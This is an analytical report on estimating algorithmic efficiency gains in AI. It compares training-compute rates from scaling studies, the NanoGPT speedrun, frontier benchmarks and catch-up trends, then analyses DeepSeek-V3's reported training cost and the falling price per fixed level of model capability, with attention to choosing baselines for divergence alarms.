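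At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolation suggests that switching from the LSTM to a Transformer trained on Kaplan's advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching to Hoffmann's advice reduces it by a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes by a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The switches to the Transformer and to Hoffmann's advice, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

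These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which cites work from September 2026. The earlier version gave a total of 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses. The revision halves the total but lowers the yearly rate only from 2.2 to 2.1. The extrapolation affects the estimate more. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year.

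### One method, several rates

An improvement whose benefit grows with scale has no single yearly rate. In the revised paper, the retro Transformer's loss above a floor of 1.9 is 74.9 × C^−0.089, where C is training compute in FLOP, and the LSTM's is 39.7 × C^−0.067. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its efficiency advantage over the LSTM depends on scale.

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Transformer's loss is 1.87 above the floor. Setting the LSTM's formula equal to 1.87 and solving for C gives 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the LSTM needs 62 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The same calculation at other budgets gives these results.

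| Transformer's budget (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Suppose three labs adopt this Transformer in the same year, each with a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and never improve it. The first lab keeps its budget constant, so its saving over the LSTM stays at 62-fold and its measured progress after the switch is zero. The second raises its budget to 10²² FLOP over eight years. Its saving grows 21-fold, which looks like algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year. The third reaches the same budget in four years and appears to progress at 2.1 times a year. The measured rates differ only because the labs' budgets grew at different speeds.

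The bottom rows of the table are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. But the problem arises whenever one curve is steeper than the other, whatever the exact values.

The rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers whose efficiency grows 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the series is always 2 times as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. That twofold advantage may not be constant, however. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, cites studies in which mixture-of-experts models reduce compute 7-fold at 10²² FLOP or 20-fold at 10²⁰, with the saving still growing.

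### Byrnes's critique and Ho's response

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes used the same reasoning to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact. If labs switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, the 2024 method would keep showing algorithmic progress even though nothing new had been invented. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes better data, longer context windows and training models to reason, which Byrnes treats as important but separate.

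Byrnes also questions an estimate of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because it may count some gains twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its chip utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The lab might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outside estimate that multiplies chip time by 60% utilization already counts that gain as growth in compute. Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress would then make expected effective compute 1.5 times too high.

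One reader of the post doubted that the 2024 method makes the mistake Byrnes describes, because the data after 2018 include models trained in the same year with different amounts of compute. In principle, that lets a statistical model separate the effect of time from the effect of compute, although the two rose so closely together that the results are noisy. Another reader pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of techniques, while recent Chinese models use dozens more, including the Muon optimizer, which may by itself halve the compute needed. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the study covered innovations only up to mid-2023.

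In an essay for Epoch AI, published a few weeks after the first version of Byrnes's post, Ho largely accepted the criticism about scale. He noted that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient. To him, their designs didn't look different enough to explain that. He concluded that almost all existing estimates were misleading. Much of what they measured came from better data, or from using a few old inventions at larger scale.

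Ho only partly accepted the new account, because it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude and doesn't explain why capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. The second objection seems strong, since an efficiency gain that grows only with training compute can't produce much progress when compute barely changes. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and kept a best guess of 10 times a year.

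The history may also be a poor guide to what a lab would do with fixed compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute budgets to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. The first lab in the example above would then make some algorithmic progress instead of none.

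### Evidence from small training runs

The NanoGPT speedrun directly measures algorithmic progress at a fixed scale. In this open contest, entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset, as fast as possible, on eight H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, stayed near 3 minutes until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months. Using only the first period would give an estimate of 15 times in about a year, while the second period shows almost no progress and the third works out at 2.7 times a year.

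Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimated the number of operations behind each record in a two-year contest. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Gundlach put the total saving at about 30 times and used it as a proxy for progress since GPT-2 in 2019, which gives 1.6 times a year over seven years. Over the two years of the contest, the same saving would be more than 5 times a year. The seven-year period makes more sense if contestants mostly used ideas that others had published since 2019, but that is an assumption.

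The rate of 1.6 times a year agrees with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose earlier version implied a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach spread that gain over 2012 to 2023 and also got 1.6. Forethought spread the same gain over 2017 to 2025 and got 1.9 times a year, or a doubling every 13 months.

The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because for 2019 to 2023, when the two sources overlap, the paper predicts a gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun implies 6.77 times. Some speedrun tricks probably work only on this contest or only on small models, and the paper may have missed some innovations.

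Because the speedrun fixes the dataset, it can't measure gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a dataset from each year, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, the total would be a factor of 44, but the newest data and recipe together cut compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year.

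Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. If so, the gain from data selection shrinks with scale while the gain from the Transformer grows, so neither gain can simply be extrapolated from small experiments.

A rate based on the cost of training reflects even more causes. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported matching GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the chips 2.5 and better data 8. If so, learning algorithms alone improved by only 1.3 times a year. An analyst who used 2.5 as the efficiency rate and then added hardware progress would count the hardware twice.

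### Efficiency at the capability frontier

Loss became a less useful measure once developers began to put more effort into training models to reason and follow instructions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues therefore estimated efficiency from a capability score that combines many benchmarks. They assumed that

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b$$

C_m is a model's capability, F_m is its training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in scale. The values of b calculated for other models rose by 0.297 a year at the capability frontier. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which gives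 the estimate of 6 times a year.

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The original Llama family gives a rate of 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including the confidence intervals, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. The formula also assumes that k never changes, so it can't represent a method that helps more at larger scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had too little data to test it.

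The central estimate also rose from 6 to 9 when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable models. The most capable models aren't always the most efficient, because a lab can reach the capability frontier by spending heavily on a mediocre recipe.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites annual growth of 4 times in compute and 6 times in efficiency, which multiply to 24 times, but adopts a conservative baseline of 10 times for effective compute. Growth at the cited rates would therefore be 2.4 times the baseline, enough to trigger an alarm set at 2 times.

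### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimates measure how quickly followers can reach a capability level with less training compute after another developer has reached it. Followers know that the level is achievable and can often train on the outputs of stronger models, so the compute they need should fall faster than the compute leaders need.

In 2025 Aaron Scher estimated algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year, using models from 2023 to 2025. He took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and set thresholds five points apart. For each threshold, he kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted more gave a 57-fold fall.

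Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain equivalent to about 40 times a year. But the newer model wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Both were widely thought to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then conceded the point.

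The critic still considered the method unreliable, because the individual lines ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. Such extremes arise easily when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that this implies a yearly rate of 5¹², or 244 million. Developers may also have trained newer models more directly for the benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

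Scher and the critic disagreed less about the number than about the method. Scher forecast that matching a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would take 20 times less compute a year later, and the critic forecast about 13 times less. Both forecasts are far above the low estimate of 3 times a year. Falling prices are a separate check on these rates, though they also reflect changes in hardware and competition.

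### Matching the estimate to the alarm

These rates suit different alarms. The table assumes that each kind of progress runs at exactly its usual rate for a year. It shows what an alarm with a limit of 2 in either direction would report if the analyst used the rate for another kind of progress.

| What happens in a year | Rate assumed | Observed divided by expected | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
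| Efficiency at the frontier rises 6× | 20×, from catch-up | 0.3 | The frontier has stalled |
| Efficiency at the frontier rises 6× | 1.6×, from small runs | 3.8 | The frontier has accelerated |
| A follower needs 20× less compute | 3×, from published models | 6.7 | The follower has made a breakthrough or hidden some compute |
| Efficiency in small runs rises 1.6× | 6×, from the frontier | 0.3 | Small-scale research has stalled |

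For capability at the frontier, 6 times a year is a reasonable starting point, with a wide band around it. If the alarm tracks loss, the 2024 figure of about 3 times a year fits better because it was estimated from loss. Both rates come from a period when compute budgets were growing fast, so the analyst should lower them if that growth slows. Otherwise, a chip shortage could trigger an alarm for algorithms as well as one for compute, even if researchers were finding new methods as fast as before.

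A frontier baseline should also allow for differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress shared across the industry improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period it studied. But the compute that different developers needed to reach the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61. When a new lab takes the lead, a jump in measured efficiency may simply reflect a lasting difference between that lab and the previous leader.

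Catch-up rates matter most for rules based on training compute. *The Closing Window* points out that a regulator must lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, or dangerous models will fall below it. Suppose a capability first required 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the capability would require about 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. If it falls by a factor of 20 each year, followers would need only 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, and a threshold based on the slower rate would miss them. The faster rate may not apply to a lab developing a new capability, because followers may depend on a stronger model that someone else has already trained.

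For small-scale research, the best baseline comes from experiments near the same budget, which suggest algorithmic progress of about 1.6 times a year. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, in a version of the speedrun that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and training settings. They cut the human record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. Progress of 1.6 times a year would bring 1.8% in two weeks, so the agents roughly matched the usual pace. The frontier rate of 6 times a year would bring 7%, and the same result would look like a slowdown against that baseline.

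## DeepSeek-V3's low training cost and the fall that was already expected

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model with a reported training cost of $5.6 million. A month later, investors took that figure to mean that leading AI had become far cheaper to build, and sold shares in companies that supply AI developers. They were in effect reacting to a divergence from the expected efficiency trend, although hardly anyone had said what V3 should have cost.

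### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Willison compared this with the 30.84 million GPU hours Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B, and quoted Karpathy's summary that V3 looked stronger with about 11 times less compute.

The $5.6 million figure covers only the training of the final model. It leaves out failed experiments, research, data collection and salaries, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* pointed out. According to unconfirmed reports at the time, DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion, or 180 times the headline cost. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole AI budget would therefore have shown a large gap that had little to do with efficiency.

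Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated even the narrow figure, which some people had suspected. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's chips had to run at only about 23% of their top speed to do that in the reported time, so the cost was, if anything, rather high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general cost formula to predict 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported figure.

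The compute estimate depends heavily on counting only active parameters. An analyst who put all 671 billion parameters into the same formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Llama 3.1 405B used, and would conclude either that V3 was inefficient or that DeepSeek had hidden most of its computing.

Investors became alarmed only after V3 had been public for a month and DeepSeek had released a free assistant and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters, in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*, that investors feared a cheap Chinese model would threaten the current leaders.

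### Amodei's cost curve

The best-known reply, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, came within days and argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about 4-fold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost a quarter to a third as much a year later. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, and Amodei judged that the difference was worth another factor of 2 in cost. Together, these two factors meant that a model like V3 could cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier and still be on trend.

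Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is about 0.7 of the expected factor of 8 and so slightly short of the trend.

The factor of 8 is a little generous because it allows a full year of progress, while Amodei elsewhere in the essay described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, a 4-fold annual fall gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and allowing for V3's lower quality raises it to between 4.5 and 6.3. The residual is then between 0.9 and 1.2, which is still on trend. If "a few" means anything from $20 million to $50 million, the residual could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 2.0, so it would at most just reach an alarm limit of 2.

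This defense is coherent, but outsiders can't check much of it. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, gave no exact cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered both the annual rate and the quality adjustment as guesses. The rate also includes cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it, so it should be somewhat too high for comparing training compute alone.

### The case that V3 was a real departure

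V3 did contain new engineering, and Amodei called some of it "genuine and impressive". Its mixture-of-experts design splits much of the network into 256 specialized parts per layer and sends each token to 8 of them, plus one part that every token uses. This saves arithmetic but requires chips to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating, and steered tokens towards parts on nearby chips. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. A method called multi-head latent attention compressed the data that the model stores about earlier text.

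*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) attributes V3's performance to these changes and uses the model to argue that AI could keep improving even if developers got no more compute. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also calls V3 "extremely good" for its compute compared with its peers. But not all of the methods were new in December. DeepSeek had published latent attention with V2 in mid-2024, so part of the surprise came from people noticing several months of work at once.

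Llama 3.1 405B and V3 differ by about the same factor in operations as in chip hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 11.6 times V3's total, while the ratio in chip hours is 11.1. The two ratios are close because each chip performed roughly 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in both projects. V3 was cheap to train because it needed far fewer operations. Its engineering mostly kept the chips busy despite a design that was difficult to run efficiently.

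Llama 3.1 405B is an awkward baseline, though. Meta chose a standard design, which uses every parameter for every token, because it thought a mixture of experts would make training less stable. That choice gave up some efficiency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month earlier, beat Llama by 77.0% to 73.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and probably cost less to train. Meta's chip time would have cost $62 million at $2 per chip-hour.

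Amodei and the people who were alarmed disagreed mostly because they were comparing V3 with different models. At Amodei's own rate of 4 times a year, the five months between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B and V3 explain a factor of only 1.8 and leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two sides could therefore have reached opposite conclusions even if they had agreed completely about the speed of progress.

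### The size of the anomaly under different baselines

If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the rate from published models, five months of progress should cut it by a factor of 1.6. The observed factor was 11.6, which leaves a factor of 7.3 unexplained. At 60 times a year, the high estimate for followers catching up with an existing capability, the expected factor is 5.5 and the unexplained factor is 2.1. Both unexplained factors would set off an alarm with a limit of 2, but the second is too close to the limit to mean much, and using chip hours instead of operations lowers it to 2.0.

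More efficient reference models than Llama 3.1 405B were available. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, three months before V3. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion training tokens, which with 72 billion parameters implies about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 times V3's compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released on the same day as the 405B model, used only about twice as much compute as V3. Against either model, the expected fall leaves less than a factor of 2 unexplained even at the slow rate, and the anomaly seems to disappear.

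Comparing compute alone understates V3's efficiency, because V3 also performed better. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 75.9%, compared with 73.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, 71.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 66.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* offers a way to convert those gaps into compute. Across 809 models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79, after adjusting for guessing. V3's log-odds were 0.14 higher than those of Llama 3.1 405B, so an older recipe would have needed about 10^(0.14/0.79), or 1.5, times as much compute to close the gap. The same calculation gives 2.0 times for Qwen2.5-72B and 4.2 times for Llama 3.1 70B.

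The table shows the factor left unexplained at three annual rates. The middle one is Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency progress.

| Reference model | Compute saved by V3 | Unexplained at 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, adjusted for score | 17.5 | 11 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted for score | 8.3 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
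| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adjusted for score | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

In the unadjusted rows, two Llama models from the same family, released on the same day, have residuals of 7.3 and 1.3 at the same rate. The adjustment reduces this disagreement, giving residuals of 11 and 5.3. The adjustment is rough because it relies on one benchmark and one average slope. The slope was only 0.47 among large models from major developers, and using that value would make every adjustment larger. V3's lead was also much wider in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro.

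When the scores are taken into account, V3 triggers the alarm against all three open models if training costs were expected to fall by a factor of 3 or 10 a year. If they were expected to fall by a factor of 60, it triggers the alarm only against Llama 3.1 405B. V3 therefore looks like a real departure from what open models had achieved, but at the slowest rate the departure is perhaps a factor of 3 to 5, well below the factor of 11 in the headlines.

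V3 mostly matched abilities that other developers had already reached, which points to a catch-up rate as the fairer baseline. But the 60-fold annual estimate relies partly on the same model V3 is being compared with. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* uses Llama 3.1 405B as the starting point for one of its trend lines, which falls about 210-fold a year. Including this steep fall from an inefficient Llama model in the baseline makes the same fall look less surprising. Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, Scher's estimate is 44-fold a year, which raises the unadjusted residual against Llama 3.1 405B from 2.1 to 2.4.

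The 60-fold estimate also didn't exist in January 2025. An analyst at the time could have used the published rate of 3 times a year or Amodei's guess of 4, and either would have set off the alarm with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference. A rate estimated later may explain the anomaly, but it doesn't show that the alarm was a mistake at the time.

### Later evidence on DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek looks less exceptional next to the closed American models. Epoch AI compared V3 with models from the leading American developers and judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency. That fits Amodei's account. It also suggests that outsiders were surprised largely because the most efficient developers didn't publish their compute, so the natural public comparison was Llama, which was less efficient.

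*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives mixed evidence on DeepSeek's efficiency. In its full sample, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, a difference that could easily be noise, while Meta's figure was 4.8. But among large models from major developers, the estimates imply that DeepSeek was about 7 times as efficient as Meta, roughly level with Google, and behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The compute figures for closed models are outsiders' guesses, so the comparison with Meta is more reliable than those with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

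That factor of 7 is almost the same as the residual against Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a trend of 3 times a year. The two figures aren't independent, because the sample runs to March 2025 and probably includes both models. Still, the match supports the explanation that DeepSeek was a more efficient developer than Meta, rather than that it made a sudden breakthrough. If so, a baseline that allowed for differences between developers would have predicted most of the gap.

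Another possible explanation is that V3's compute count leaves out an input. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could have saved compute. Those reports concerned R1 and don't affect V3's compute count. If V3 had also learned from another developer's model, its compute count would overstate its efficiency, as DistilBERT's did.

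DeepSeek's training remained efficient after V3. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 16% more than V3. At the time, no other model in Scher's dataset had reached the same capability score with less training compute. Part of the efficiency gain came from letting the model reason at length before answering, which increases the compute needed to run it but not the training figure.

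## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

Developers seldom disclose what a model cost to train, but they publish what they charge for using it. Analysts can therefore use public data to build a baseline for how much the price of a given level of performance should fall each year. Published estimates of this decline range from less than 2 times to 900 times a year, mostly because they are based on the prices of different things. Prices also depend on competition and chip supply, so they can depart from their trend even while models keep improving at the same rate.

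### From price lists to a trend line

The method closely resembles Scher's for training compute but uses prices instead of FLOP. An analyst picks a benchmark score, keeps each model that reaches it at a lower price than any earlier model, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the prices.

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks, using a price per million tokens that gives input three times the weight of output. One of the scores was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023. Five later models set new lows: GPT-4 Turbo at $15, Mistral Large at $6, Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50, Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 and, in December 2024, Phi 4 at $0.12. The fitted trend falls from $53 to $0.08 over those 21 months, or by a factor of 40 per year.

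GPT-4 Turbo cost three times what the trend line predicts and Mistral Large four times, while Haiku cost about a third of the prediction and Flash about a fifth. An alarm that triggers at a factor of 2 in either direction would therefore go off for four of the six models that define the trend. Prices fall in steps, and one step took the price from $6 to $0.50 within a week. A price alarm needs a much wider band, or has to average over several releases.

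Across all benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The slowest trend is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the fastest is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Both end with Phi 4 at $0.12. The slowest starts at $3.25 eighteen months earlier, and the fastest at $7.50 only seven months earlier. The fastest trend includes just four models. Without Phi 4, the next new lows would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the price would have fallen by a factor of about 150 a year instead of 900.

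Epoch AI warned that the fastest price declines were all recent and might not last. When it used only prices from 2024 onwards, the median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year, so the choice of period alone changes the expected price after one year by a factor of 4. It also noted that developers seemed to be training models with particular benchmarks in mind more often. A small, cheap model that does unusually well on one benchmark would make the price of capability appear to fall sharply.

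### Separating competition, hardware and algorithms

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) gives a much lower estimate. It multiplies archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of running the whole test. For GPQA Diamond, the data include 138 prices for 93 models. The paper also covers AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

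Instead of fixing one score, they fitted a single equation to models with many different scores:

$$\ln P=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln\frac{S}{1-S}+\beta_2 t$$

P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the share of questions the model gets right, and t is time in years. The S term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how the cost of a given score changes over time. That cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

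The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 per year on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the interval includes a rise in cost.

To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rival hosts sell access to the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of serving it. The rates fell to 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. This suggests that competition accounts for a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, but the intervals overlap so much that the true effect on GPQA Diamond could easily be zero.

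The next step removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year and multiplied both rates by 0.7. This gives 3.2 and 3.3, hence their estimate of about 3 times a year for algorithms. But the 30% in the title of the source they cite is the annual improvement in performance per dollar, which implies that cost falls only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5 and 3.6. With the more recent hardware figure of 49% a year, both rates come to 3.1, so the error makes little difference.

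The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, not just the best-value ones, the GPQA Diamond rate dropped from 4.6 to 1.2 times a year. Correcting for hardware lowered it to 0.85, which would mean that algorithms were getting worse. They reasonably object to that reading because many developers aim for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. Still, the rate of 3 times a year describes the best-value models and shouldn't be used as the expected rate for a typical one.

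Like the training estimates, this estimate is what remains after other factors are accounted for, and it includes the effect of better data. But it concerns the cost of running a model, so its similarity to the threefold yearly reduction in training compute estimated from published models may be a coincidence.

### When tokens get cheaper and tasks don't

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis left out reasoning models, because they write many more tokens and a comparison by token price would mislead. An invented example shows how. An older model charges $10 per million output tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per question, so an answer costs 1 cent. A year later its successor charges $4 but reasons at length and writes 5,000 tokens, so an answer costs 2 cents. With its reasoning turned down, the successor writes 800 tokens and scores the same as the older model. (Input tokens are ignored.)

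| Measure | Older model | Successor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $4 | Falls 2.5× |
| Cost per answer at the usual setting | 1 cent | 2 cents | Rises 2× |
| Cost per answer at the older model's score | 1 cent | 0.32 cents | Falls 3.1× |

If the baseline predicts a threefold fall, the token price and the cost at a fixed score are both close to the trend. The cost at the usual setting is six times the prediction and would be flagged as a divergence, but a buyer at that setting also gets better answers, so the comparison does not hold capability fixed.

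Real models show the same effect. In *Switchcraft* (2026), which tested a system for sending each request to a suitable model, Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query. Qwen split the same input into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer outputs. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower list price cost more in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning hidden from the buyer made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning runs.

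Token prices still matter more than token counts when the prices are far apart. On a benchmark of 50 tasks in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), GLM-5.3-flash wrote 1.5 times as much as Claude Opus 5, but its run cost $2, compared with $50 for Opus. Token counts probably determine which model is cheaper to run mainly when list prices are similar.

The gap between token price and task cost also explains only part of why Epoch AI's rates are higher than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of running the test and found similar declines. Where the two differed most, the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the cost of the test by a factor of 200. Gundlach and colleagues also attribute their lower rates to studying a later period, after the market's first rapid price cuts, and to having nearly ten times as many models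 per benchmark.

### Which price, and at what level

Epoch AI has since switched to measuring the price per completed question. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. He uses the cheapest way to reach each score, which may be the same model at a cheaper reasoning setting.

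The price in the example used to publicize this trend fell much faster than the trend itself. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's o3 models reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a fall that *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts at about 725-fold. At 13 times a year, the price should fall 47-fold in 18 months, so Luna was about 15 times cheaper than the trend implied. Almost any rule for detecting divergence would flag a gap that large, unless the analyst expects prices to fall faster at demanding scores.

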